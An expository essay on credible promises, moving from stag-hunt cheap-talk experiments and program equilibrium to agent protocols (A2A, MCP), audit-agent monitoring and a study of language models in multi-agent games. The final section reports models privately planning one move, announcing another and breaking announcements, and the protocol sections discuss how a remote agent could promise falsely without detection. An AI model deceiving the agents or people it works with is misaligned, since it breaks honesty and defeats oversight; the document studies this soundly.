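Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare when 8*p* ≥ 7, so *p* must be at least 7/8. If Calliope is only 80 percent sure that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope should hunt hare, which has an expected payoff of 7.8, compared with 7.2 for stag.

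Artemis sends the message "I will hunt stag". Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. A message is self-committing if the sender does best by doing what it says when the receiver believes it. Artemis's message is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. If Artemis has already decided to hunt hare, she gets 8 if Calliope believes the message and hunts stag, and 7 if Calliope hunts hare. Artemis therefore wants to be believed even when she is lying, so her message is not self-signalling.

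Other games give different results. When two friends want to eat together and one says which of several equally good restaurants she is going to, her message passes both tests, because misleading her friend would leave her eating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two people on a joint project get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to work hard, even if the other believes it.

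Aumann concluded that in his stag hunt an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). A message favours one hypothesis over another only if the sender is more likely to send it under the first. If Artemis would announce stag whether she planned to hunt stag or hare, her message should not change how confident Calliope is that she will hunt stag.

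Joseph Farrell answered the argument in 1988, before it appeared in print. He found it compelling if Artemis chooses her move before her message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if she sends the message first. In 1996, he and Rabin acknowledged the argument's force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the disagreement as being over which tests a message must pass to deserve belief. Farrell requires only that it be self-committing, while Aumann requires it to be self-signalling too.

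Whether Artemis chooses before or after sending her message affects what it can be evidence of. If she has already chosen, the message reports an existing intention, but she would send the same message if she had chosen to hunt hare. If she has not chosen, she has no intention to report yet. Once she sends the message and expects Calliope to believe it, she has a reason to hunt stag. Calliope may then be right to rely on her, although the message was not a true report when Artemis sent it and would have violated FIPA's sincerity condition.

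But this reasoning is circular. Artemis will hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will, and she can be that sure only if she expects Calliope to believe her message. Calliope should believe it only if she expects Artemis to reason this way. If both expect the message to have no effect, it has none, and they hunt hare. Charness observes that both views are internally consistent, so he tested what people do.

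### What students did in Barcelona and Manchester

Charness's experiment involved 252 people, mostly students, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They played ten periods, with new random pairs and a randomly chosen sender each time. The sender marked A (hare) or B (stag) on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". After the receiver had seen the slip, both players chose. One version of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, in pesetas.

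Without messages, players in this version chose stag 29 percent of the time. With messages, 89 of 90 senders announced stag, and 79 of those 89 (88.8 percent) then hunted it. That is just above the 87.5 percent needed to make stag worthwhile for the receiver. A receiver who always answered the announcement with stag would have averaged about 79.9 pesetas, against 78.9 for one who always answered with hare. Receivers hunted stag in 85 of the 89 cases, and 77 of the 90 pairs caught a stag.

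These results partly support both sides. As Aumann predicted, the message did not distinguish stag hunters from hare hunters, since all but one sender announced stag. But contrary to his argument, it greatly changed what people did. Receivers could trust the announcement mainly because exchanging messages had made stag hunting so much more common.

The students probably did not simply feel bound by what they had written. In a control session with a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did.

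Charness also tested Farrell's point about order by having senders record their move before writing the message. Receivers knew this. He used a slightly safer game, in which a lone stag hunter gets 10 pesetas instead of nothing. Senders announced stag in 147 of 180 pairs but had chosen it in only 84 of the 147, or 57 percent. With these payoffs, a receiver does better on average by hunting stag only if the probability that the sender chose it is above 6/7, or about 86 percent (Charness gives 5/6, apparently a slip). Results varied widely among the groups of six. In pairs where the sender announced stag, senders and receivers in one group chose it in all 60 of their decisions, while those in another chose it in only 3 of 46.

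This treatment comes closest to verifying a stated intention, because the senders had already made their choice. Of the 85 senders who had chosen stag, 84 announced it, but so did 63 of the 95 who had chosen hare. The other 32 admitted to hare, although lying carried no penalty and might have gained them something. Because of their honesty, an announcement of stag raised the probability of stag from 47 to 57 percent, which is evidence of an intention but much too weak to act on in this game.

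Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, obtained results much closer to Aumann's prediction. At the University of Manchester, 160 students played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the sessions with communication, both players simultaneously announced their intentions by computer before choosing. The table gives the payoffs, in points, for the two main games and a third added later.

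| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Both hunt hare | 800 each | 700 each | 900 each |
| Hare hunter whose partner hunts stag | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Lone stag hunter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreements on stag that both kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 | 18 of 25 |

In Game I, a hare hunter gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so gains nothing by lying. In Game II, as in Aumann's game, a hare hunter gains if a lie persuades the other to hunt stag, and three quarters of the agreements failed. The students had played the two games similarly without communication, so the difference seems to come from whether they believed the messages. Players of Game II had good reason not to, since those who said they would hunt stag did so only 45 percent of the time.

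In Game III, a hare hunter wants the other to hunt hare as well, so an announcement of stag passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. But the students announced stag only about half the time and mostly ended up hunting hare. Clark and colleagues suggest that 900 points each was too good to risk for 1,000, which would have left the students little reason to announce stag even though the message was credible.

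Charness repeated Game II in Barcelona with his own procedure. All 120 senders announced stag and 107 of them hunted it, so the payoffs alone do not explain why the two experiments disagree. His senders wrote on paper, and only one player in each pair made an announcement. The students in the two experiments may also have had different expectations of one another. He reached no firm conclusion about the cause. A receiver therefore cannot tell from the payoffs alone how far to trust an announcement. It needs a record of how similar senders have behaved under similar rules. Records of students are a poor substitute for records of programs, including the language models that researchers have since tested in comparable games.

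### Adding a forfeit

The hunters can change the payoffs instead of estimating how honest the senders are. Suppose each leaves a deposit with a third party and loses an amount *b* of it, in the same units as Aumann's payoffs, for announcing stag and then hunting hare. Suppose also that Calliope hunts stag if Artemis announces it and hare if Artemis says nothing. If Artemis has decided to hunt hare, she gets 8 − *b* by lying and 7 by keeping quiet. When *b* is more than 1, she no longer gains from lying, and the message becomes self-signalling.

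A forfeit slightly above 1 does not guarantee that Artemis will hunt stag, because she may come to doubt that Calliope believed her. Let *q* be the probability Artemis assigns to Calliope hunting stag. After announcing stag, Artemis expects 9*q* from keeping her word and 7 + *q* − *b* from breaking it, so she keeps it if *q* is at least (7 − *b*)/8.

| Forfeit *b* | Gain from a successful lie, compared with silence | Lowest *q* at which Artemis keeps her word |
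|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 2 | −1 | 5/8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3/8 |
| 8 | −7 | 0 |

With a forfeit of 2, Artemis has no reason to announce stag while planning to hunt hare. But if she later puts Calliope's chance of hunting stag at one half, she will hunt hare and accept the forfeit. Only a forfeit above 7 makes stag her better choice whatever she expects Calliope to do.

The third party has to be able to see what Artemis hunted. Seeing her catch is not enough, because she could hide the hares and come home empty-handed, as an honest hunter would if Calliope had not joined her for the stag. Calliope must also know what Artemis stands to gain. If a rival secretly pays Artemis 3 to send Calliope after a stag alone, a successful lie is worth 11 − *b*, and a forfeit of 2 no longer deters it.

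If these conditions hold, Calliope can predict what Artemis will do without knowing why. With a forfeit of 8, Artemis hunts stag whether she would never break her word or would break it for a gain of 1, so Calliope cannot learn which is true even from a hundred successful hunts. If the third party then returns the deposits, those hunts give her no evidence that Artemis will keep a promise without one. The forfeit may well give Artemis a real intention to hunt stag, but Calliope infers that intention from the deposit, and she would have no grounds for the inference if Artemis did not care about the money.

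The prospect of future losses can deter cheating, as a deposit would. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that could both raise their profits by cutting output. One firm proposes that both cut output and return to normal competition if either cheats. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about later profits, but a firm that plans to cheat would also make it, because it gains from one period of its rival's restraint. The proposal would become self-signalling if cheating led to something sufficiently worse than normal competition.

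Another option is to charge for sending the message. Charness reports Sjaak Hurkens's theoretical result that a sender who can pay to send messages must get her preferred outcome, however small the fee. Charness adds that the same theory predicts successful stag hunts if lying causes the sender even slight discomfort. Either is far smaller than the forfeit above 1, but the theory relies on a different and more demanding account of how the players reason. In Barcelona, some students announced stag after they had already chosen hare, which suggests that slight discomfort is not always enough.

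### Exchanging source code

Programs can do something that the hunters cannot, which is to show each other how they will decide. In Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program to a computer, which runs the programs to determine the players' moves. Each program can also read the others' text as a file. Applied to the stag hunt, Tennenholtz's simplest program would be:

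```
if my program = the other player's program
then hunt stag
else hunt hare
```

If Artemis and Calliope both submit this text, the comparison succeeds and they get 9 each. If Calliope submits anything else, the comparison fails, Artemis's program hunts hare, and Calliope gets at most 7. Neither can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Each program contains the promise "I will hunt stag if you are bound to do the same" and checks the condition before acting. Artemis no longer needs to be 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag, because her own program hunts stag only when the other program is identical and will therefore hunt stag too, so she gets at least 7.

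Tennenholtz's example was the prisoner's dilemma, where cheap talk fails completely. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for the joint project, two copies of the corresponding program work hard and get 7 each. A player who submits a different program gets at most 6, because the partner then slacks.

He also proved a general result about a player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on her. In the stag hunt it is 7, since Artemis can always get at least that by hunting hare. If a choice of strategies, random ones included, gives every player at least her threat point, then some program equilibrium produces the same payoffs. The proof uses a longer program that contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's text differs from the rest, the others' programs hold her to her threat point. The result also covers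 the outcome in which both hunters chase hares for 7 each, so exchanging code makes it possible for them to hunt stag together but does not ensure that they will.

The model assumes that the players agree on a programming language and that every program finishes with a decision. Tennenholtz ensures that programs finish by using a language without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the model to a version with general programs, in which a player's payoff falls as its program uses more computing time.

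Two agents on separate servers would find it harder to guarantee that the text they exchange is the program that runs. Tennenholtz's computer both compares the files and executes them, so nobody can show one program and run another. Without such a computer, Artemis could send Calliope the agreed text and run a program that always hunts hare. Tennenholtz also notes that the computer may only choose the players' moves, not carry them out. Artemis's program could then select stag while Artemis hunted hare. To prevent this, the players would need either a system that acts directly on the output or a penalty for departing from it.

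Comparing texts is easy, and neither program has to understand the other. But the comparison is so strict that if Calliope's copy contains one extra space, both programs hunt hare when they would otherwise have hunted stag. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run their opponents' code to see what it does, so that opponents that act alike get the same treatment. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use a logic of provability to build agents that can cooperate without having identical code. Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), apply the same kind of analysis to institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Once the texts can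 differ, however, each program has to work out how the other will behave, which is the task Wooldridge gave to an outside checker.

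## What A2A and MCP messages let an auditor check

Tennenholtz's players can rely on each other's programs because one computer holds both texts and runs them. Companies that deploy agents today rarely show outsiders how those agents work, but they still need a way for agents to cooperate. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it over that June. Within a year, more than 150 organisations supported it, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

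The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, which means that agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a card, a task ID and the states that the task passes through remain visible. An auditor on the receiving side starts with the same information.

### A report due at noon

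In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client, and the agent that does it is the server, or remote agent. They exchange four main kinds of object:

- An agent card is a file in which the remote agent publishes its name, skills, network address and login requirements.
- A message carries text, files or structured data in either direction.
- A task is a unit of work, to which the remote agent gives an ID and a state.
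- An artifact is a result, such as a document.

Suppose that a client needs a sales report by noon. The exchange might go as follows.

| Time | What the client receives or sends | Claim about the future |
|---|---|---|
| 8:58 | Reads the agent card, which lists "sales reports" as a skill | A general one, about what the agent can do |
| 9:00 | Sends a message asking for the report by noon | None, since this is a request |
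| 9:01 | Receives a message: "I can have it by noon" | Yes, in free text |
| 9:02 | Confirms, and receives a task in the state "submitted" | None |
| 9:03 | Receives the state "working" with a message: "On track for noon" | Only in the text |
| 11:50 | Receives the report as an artifact, and the state "completed" | None |

No field in this exchange defines what the sender must believe or intend. The agent card comes closest to a standing promise, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the protocol's fields, describes skills only as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at". A task has no field for a deadline. A message has a required field for the sender's role, but it shows only whether the client or the server sent the message.

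Unlike KQML and FIPA messages, A2A messages have no label for the type of act, so the client has to infer from the wording whether "I can have it by noon" is an offer, a forecast or a promise. If the client runs on a language model, a different model might classify the same message differently.

The task states are more precise, but none of them expresses a commitment to perform the task. "Submitted" means that the remote agent has acknowledged the task, "working" that it is processing it, and "rejected" that it has decided not to perform it. A2A has no state for having decided to perform the task, which FIPA agents announced by sending "agree". A stalling agent that sent "agree" broke FIPA's sincerity condition. If it writes "On track for noon" under A2A, it breaks no sincerity rule, although the state "working" would be false if the agent were doing nothing.

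An agent can also reject a task after starting it, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". The difference between "can't" and "won't" matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the agent meant what it wrote at 9:01, but the same state covers both. The agent may attach an explanation, but this is its own account of why it stopped.

### The missing promise

The message from 9:01 may not be in the task's record. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that agents can use messages to negotiate whether to accept a task. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, messages sent before a task exists might not enter its history, and the remote agent, which has the most reason to omit the promise, decides which messages to keep. The specification bars clients from relying on messages for critical information or assuming that the agent will store them, unless the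 two sides have agreed on this separately. A client that expects a dispute should keep its own copies, and could also ask the agent to repeat the deadline once the task exists.

The state "completed" is another claim by the remote agent. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a detailed report on climate change and receives a heading, then a message that the task is complete. The example is surely abridged, but an agent that stopped after the heading could send the same valid sequence, so the client has to open the report to check whether it is complete. The client should also record the arrival time on its own clock, since the timestamp on a task state is optional and comes from the remote agent.

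A2A requires accuracy in a few places. For example, each network address on a card must be correct, and anyone can test it by connecting. The specification has no comparable requirement for a statement such as "I can have it by noon".

### Between the agent and its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server lists its functions and describes the inputs each one accepts. The agent calls a function and gets back a result or an error.

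To produce the sales report, the remote agent might query a database at 9:10 and call an upload function at 11:50. An auditor who can read these calls learns what the agent did without having to interpret a promise. The list of functions available to the agent could also show that it had no way to reach the sales figures. But under A2A, the client sees neither the calls nor the list. Any records of the calls are with the company that runs the remote agent or with the owners of its tools.

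MCP also leaves most of the meaning of a call to the agent. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function called "book_flight". The server can require a date in the right format, but nothing in MCP ensures that the agent and the tool interpret booking a flight in the same way.

### What the 2026 analyses find missing

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and found that most handle the transport and format of messages well but do little to help agents agree on what the messages mean. They scored whether each protocol helps agents ask for clarification, maintain shared context, and verify meaning. They judged that MCP does none of these, while A2A supports clarification and shared context and partly supports verification. The scores are qualitative judgements based mostly on official specifications.

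They illustrate the problem with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". They write that current protocols have no built-in way for an agent to ask which Springfield, as a human travel agent would. But their own table credits A2A with explicit support for clarification, and the table seems to be right. A2A has an "input required" state, and the specification shows an agent using it to ask a customer where he wants to fly.

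Yuan and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking plans and results against a precise description of the goal, including permissions, units and the evidence for a claim. This could establish that the sales report covers the right quarter, but even with a protocol that earned full marks, it could not establish at 9:01 that the agent intended to write the report.

The limited success of KQML and FIPA has been attributed partly to their reliance on hand-built formal vocabularies, which made them too rigid for open-ended use. Natural language and data schemas removed the need to build these vocabularies, but developers now have to settle questions of meaning in prompts and in code written for each application. For example, two companies can both follow A2A and still disagree about whether "on track" was a commitment.

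A second analysis, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), examines whether groups of agents could govern themselves. It checks five protocols for six features: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to humans, and an audit log. No protocol fully supports any of them. Kang and Diponegoro require a log that nobody can alter unnoticed and that lets an auditor reconstruct a decision. MCP gets partial credit for the log because its tool calls produce structured responses, while A2A gets none. One of A2A's example extensions adds identifiers for tracing related messages across systems, but it does not protect the log.

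The verdict on escalation is rather strict, since an A2A agent can pause a task in the state "authorization required" until a human approves a destructive action, though the protocol doesn't define when it must. None of the six features concerns sincerity. Agents could have all six and still deceive one another, although there would be a thorough record of the deception.

Extensions can add what A2A leaves out. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and messages can then carry extra fields. Kang and Diponegoro note that extensions may also define new states, although nobody had used one for governance. A designer could add an "accepted" state with a debtor, a creditor and a deadline, which would let the client monitor the commitment as Singh proposed. An extension could also add a field for the sender's intention, but that field would be as hard to check as FIPA's "agree".

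Of the protocols Kang and Diponegoro studied, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is closest to FIPA. They write that it draws on FIPA's language and has typed acts for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. A message marked "accept" at 9:01 would settle whether the remote agent had taken the job. However, they mention no rule about what the sender of an "accept" must intend, and Yuan and colleagues do not credit IBM's protocol with verification. (Their table also includes two unrelated protocols called ACP.) The typed acts may not matter much in practice, because ACP's developers announced in August 2025 that they were winding down separate work on it and joining A2A. Kang and Diponegoro still treated it as a separate protocol in June 2026.

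### Signatures, credentials and logs

These protocols use cryptography, which can establish who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it, but none of them is meant to detect lies.

A provider can sign its agent card. It puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that both sides work from identical text. It then computes a signature with its private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the card. The signature may include a link to the public key, but a forger could sign a false card and link to its own key, so the client also needs a reason to think the key belongs to the provider.

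A2A makes signatures on Agent Cards optional and has no signature field for messages. Messages rely on ordinary web encryption, which uses a certificate to show the client that it has reached a particular domain. If a remote agent promises a report by noon, the client can be confident at the time that the promise came from that domain, but it has little to show an auditor later. Both ends of the connection share the keys that protect the messages, so the client could have written the promise itself. To prove to a third party that the remote agent made the promise, the client needs a signature on the message, which the two sides would have to add themselves.

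Credentials show what an agent is allowed to do, which is separate from what it intends. A client's login token shows the server that someone has granted the client access. According to the Linux Foundation, the purchasing scheme AP2 records cryptographic evidence that a user consented to a purchase. An agent can have that consent without intending to complete the purchase. Google listed trustworthy identity, delegated authority and reputation among the areas where it wanted further standards to complement A2A.

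A tamper-evident log protects the order of events as well as their content. One common design gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on everything before it:

h₁ = H(entry₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is practically impossible to obtain from a different text. If the promise is the second entry and the remote agent later changes "by noon" to "by Friday", h₂ and every fingerprint after it change too. An auditor who received the original h₅ will notice the mismatch. If nobody outside has a copy of h₅, whoever runs the log can change the entry and recompute the whole chain. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

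Suppose all these protections are in place and the remote agent's private plan is "promise noon, write nothing". It sends its message at 9:01.

1. The signature is valid, because the agent used its own key.
2. The certificate is valid, because the server is at the domain it claims.
3. The credentials are valid, because the client's owner did authorise the request.
4. The log is intact, because nobody has altered it.

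None of these results depends on the plan, so an honest agent would produce all four too. A forged message from an honest agent's account would fail the first check even if it described the agent's intention correctly.

The signature becomes more useful after noon, because the agent can no longer deny its promise. Signatures can also expose some false statements earlier. If the agent tells each of two clients that it will work for them alone from 11 to 12, the clients can compare the signed messages and prove that one is false. They would still not know whether the agent had lied or made a scheduling mistake.

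Other evidence concerns the program that sent the message. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry for reports from independent validators. According to Kang and Diponegoro, the validators can use secure hardware, cryptographic proofs about a model's computation, or repeated execution backed by a deposit. This evidence could help show that the program an auditor has read is the one that ran, which Wooldridge's checker and Tennenholtz's players both need to know. If the agent is ordinary code, a proof about that code then applies to the agent's promise. For a language model, the evidence might show which model wrote "I can have it by noon", but not what the model was going to do next.

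### Audit agents and the deployer's intent

Some proposals go further and claim to verify an agent's intent. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which small "audit agents" continuously compare an agent's behaviour with its deployer's intent. Before a task starts, the deployer writes an Intent Specification, a file that sets out the agent's goals, forbidden actions, policies, and the conditions that call for extra checks.

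Whenever the agent uses a tool, a layer of software between the agent and the tool creates a receipt:

Rᵢ = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, tᵢ, σ⟩

The receipt records the tool, the time tᵢ, and hashes of the tool's input and output. A trusted verifier provides the signature σ, so the agent cannot write its own receipts. The audit agents read the log of receipts and apply fixed rules, such as a ban on certain tools. They also use a statistical model to detect patterns that resemble past misbehaviour, and a language-based check to compare the agent's explanations and outputs with the specification. The system combines the three results into a score. If it falls below a threshold, the system can prompt the agent to justify itself, restrict its tools or pause it.

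This is a sensible way for a company to supervise its own agent. To enforce a rule against using the payment system, for instance, an auditor needs only the tool names on the receipts. Checking the content of an action also requires the original text, because a hash does not reveal it. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the text is the right one.

The client waiting for its sales report has a different interest, which is whether the agent intends to send it. If the deployer's specification tells the agent to keep customers from going elsewhere, a false promise may comply with the specification and serve the deployer's intent. The audit agents would have no reason to object unless one of the policies required honesty towards customers. An agent that does intend to send the report, on the other hand, might violate the specification by trying to use a forbidden tool, and the system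 would stop it.

Gupta's wider aim is to observe and verify an agent's "internal goals", but the receipts record external actions. The system comes closest to this aim in the challenge, when it asks the agent why it made a choice. It signs the answer, which proves only that the agent gave it, and checks it against the receipts. This can catch an agent that falsely claims to have queried a database. But if the agent did query the database, the receipts are consistent with any reason it gives for doing so, true or false.

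A deployer could adapt the system to monitor promises by treating each outgoing message as an action with a receipt and adding a rule that every promised report must arrive by its deadline. The audit agents could also warn the client at 11:30 that the agent had not yet opened the sales database, if the deployer wanted the client to know.

Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, with agents built on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that could search, run code and edit files. These are small models by current standards. The text and the results table of the paper do not agree with each other:

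| Measure | No verifier | Simple log monitoring | Gupta's system, in the table | Gupta's system, in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to detect a violation | 35.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 | under 12 |
| Seconds from detection to remedy | 18.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 | about 6 |
| Episodes reconstructed exactly | 62% | 73% | 85% | 85% |
| False alarms | 15% | 12% | 9% | under 7% |

The text also gives the improvement in detection time over log monitoring as 12.4 percent, but the table's figures imply about 45 percent. The reconstruction measure is also puzzling. Gupta defines it as the share of episodes in which signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions, yet the version without a verifier scores 62 percent. It is also unclear why the full system fails to reconstruct 15 percent of episodes if every action leaves a receipt, as the design requires.

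Both new components seem to speed up detection. Detection took 9.8 seconds longer without the audit agents, which made it almost exactly as slow as simple log monitoring, and 13.4 seconds longer without the receipts. But the four measures do not include the share of violations that the system missed. An average detection time means little without that share, because a system could detect some violations within 12 seconds and miss half of the total.

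The false alarms would also be a burden in ordinary use. Suppose the table's 9 percent false-alarm rate applies to whole episodes, and 10 episodes in 1,000 contain a violation. Even if the system detected all 10, it would also raise about 89 false alarms among the other 990, so only about one alarm in ten would be genuine. A deployer that automatically paused the agent at each alarm would sometimes make it break promises it would otherwise have kept.

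## Language models that announce a move and then choose

Under A2A, a remote agent can keep its plans private, so its client cannot compare a promise with what the agent planned when it made the promise. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment by having each agent write down a plan before it sends a message. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, used this method with language models that played games for points.

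Five agents played ten rounds together. Each round had three stages:

1. **Private plan.** Each agent wrote down the move it intended to make, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others' announcements. No other agent saw this text.
2. **Announcement.** The agents announced their intended moves to the group in a fixed order, so the later ones had read the earlier announcements.
3. **Action.** After reading all the announcements, each agent privately chose the move that counted.

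The agents then saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs. They gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, and each agent reread these scores before making its next plan.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In 18 conditions, five copies of one model played one of six games. In the other 108, one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. Twenty trials of each condition produced about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). The results may not hold for the newer models released since.

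| Game | Choice | Payoff with five players |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and the diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if at most two go, otherwise −5; staying home pays 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0 and the others 1; if nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5 |
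| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Agents keep their catch if the total is at most 15; otherwise everyone gets 0 |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens out of 5 | The tokens kept, plus a fifth of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times one's own |

### Plan, announcement and action

For each agent in each round, Shi and colleagues compared the move in its plan, the move it announced, and the move it made. They call it promise deception when the announcement differs from the plan, and commitment breaking when the action differs from the announcement. "Commitment" here means only an announced move. The announcements were cheap talk and created no obligation of the kind Singh described.

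The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that had also differed from the plan:

PR = N(action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / N(action ≠ announcement)

N counts agent-rounds. Here are ten invented ones from the Public Goods game, where each number is a contribution in tokens.

| Agent-round | Plan | Announcement | Action | Promise deception | Commitment breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
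| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | no | yes |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The rate of promise deception is 5/10, or 50 percent, and the rate of commitment breaking is 6/10, or 60 percent. Four of the six broken announcements had differed from the plan, so the premeditation rate is 4/6, or about 67 percent. In agent-round 9, the agent planned to mislead the group but then did what it had announced, so the round counts only towards promise deception.

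The paper's formula and its text classify agent-round 6 differently. The agent contributed 2 tokens, which matched neither its plan nor its announcement. The formula counts this as premeditated, but the text excludes cases where the plan did not predict the action. Excluding this agent-round from the numerator would lower the rate to 3/6, or 50 percent. The formula and the text always agree in games with only two moves, because a plan and an action that both differ from the announcement must then be the same move.

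### How often the models broke their word

The table gives the percentage of announcements each model broke when playing with copies of itself. The premeditation rate, calculated from the paper's breakdown of cases, is in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
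| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 (4.5) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public Goods | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 15 (76) | 0 (no cases) | 25 (75) |

How often each model broke its announcements varied widely by game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of them in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3 percent in Weakest Link. Across games, Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent, and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A receiver that had watched one of these models play Weakest Link would have learned very little about how it would behave in the Diner's Dilemma.

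The payoffs explain some of this. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that plans to order the expensive dish saves 1.20 for every other diner it persuades to order the cheap one, so it has a reason to lie. In Weakest Link, an agent that plans to make no effort gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by promising more. GPT-5.2 and Claude kept their word most often in Weakest Link. In every trial, all five Claude agents announced the maximum effort, made it, and earned 5 points each.

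Shi and colleagues emphasise that broken announcements were mostly premeditated. Across the 18 conditions, agents broke about 49 percent of their announcements, and about 79 percent of those had contradicted the agent's plan. They write in the introduction that the latter rate was above 96 percent for GPT-5.2 and Llama in both the Diner's Dilemma and El Farol, but GPT-5.2's rate in El Farol was about 32 percent.

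When an agent's private plan contradicted its announcement, it broke the announcement about 90 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the two agreed. An auditor who could read the plans would therefore have had a useful warning before the agents acted, though these averages combine very different games.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a contradiction between GPT-5.2's plan and its announcement gave no warning that the agent would break the announcement. The agent broke its announcement in only 13 of the 197 agent-rounds where the two conflicted, but in 279 of the 803 where they agreed. The plan matched the agent's eventual move in only 54 percent of the 1,000 agent-rounds, barely better than chance.

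GPT-5.2 may simply have changed its plan after hearing from the other agents. Each agent writes its plan before that point, and the best move in this game depends on whether anyone else will volunteer. The measure may also miss conditional plans. For example, an agent might plan to volunteer unless someone else offers, announce that it will volunteer, and then withdraw when another agent offers. It has followed its plan, but the measure records only "volunteer" as the intended move and counts the withdrawal as an impulsive breach.

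### False announcements with cooperative moves

Breaking an announcement did not always harm the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 1.20 to its share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it whatever the others do. But if all five order it, each gets 2 points, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish. The three models behaved as follows:

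| Model | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheap in the first round, then mostly expensive | Expensive | 26.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |

Llama made the most false announcements, and its groups earned the most. Claude's groups made only false announcements in the first round and became much more honest afterward, but they ordered the same food as before and earned no more.

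If Llama's plans reflect its intentions, its announcements would have violated FIPA's sincerity condition almost every time. They were still informative, because a receiver that had learned to expect the opposite would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The receiver would need a record of the same model in the same game, since Llama usually did what it had announced in the Tragedy of the Commons.

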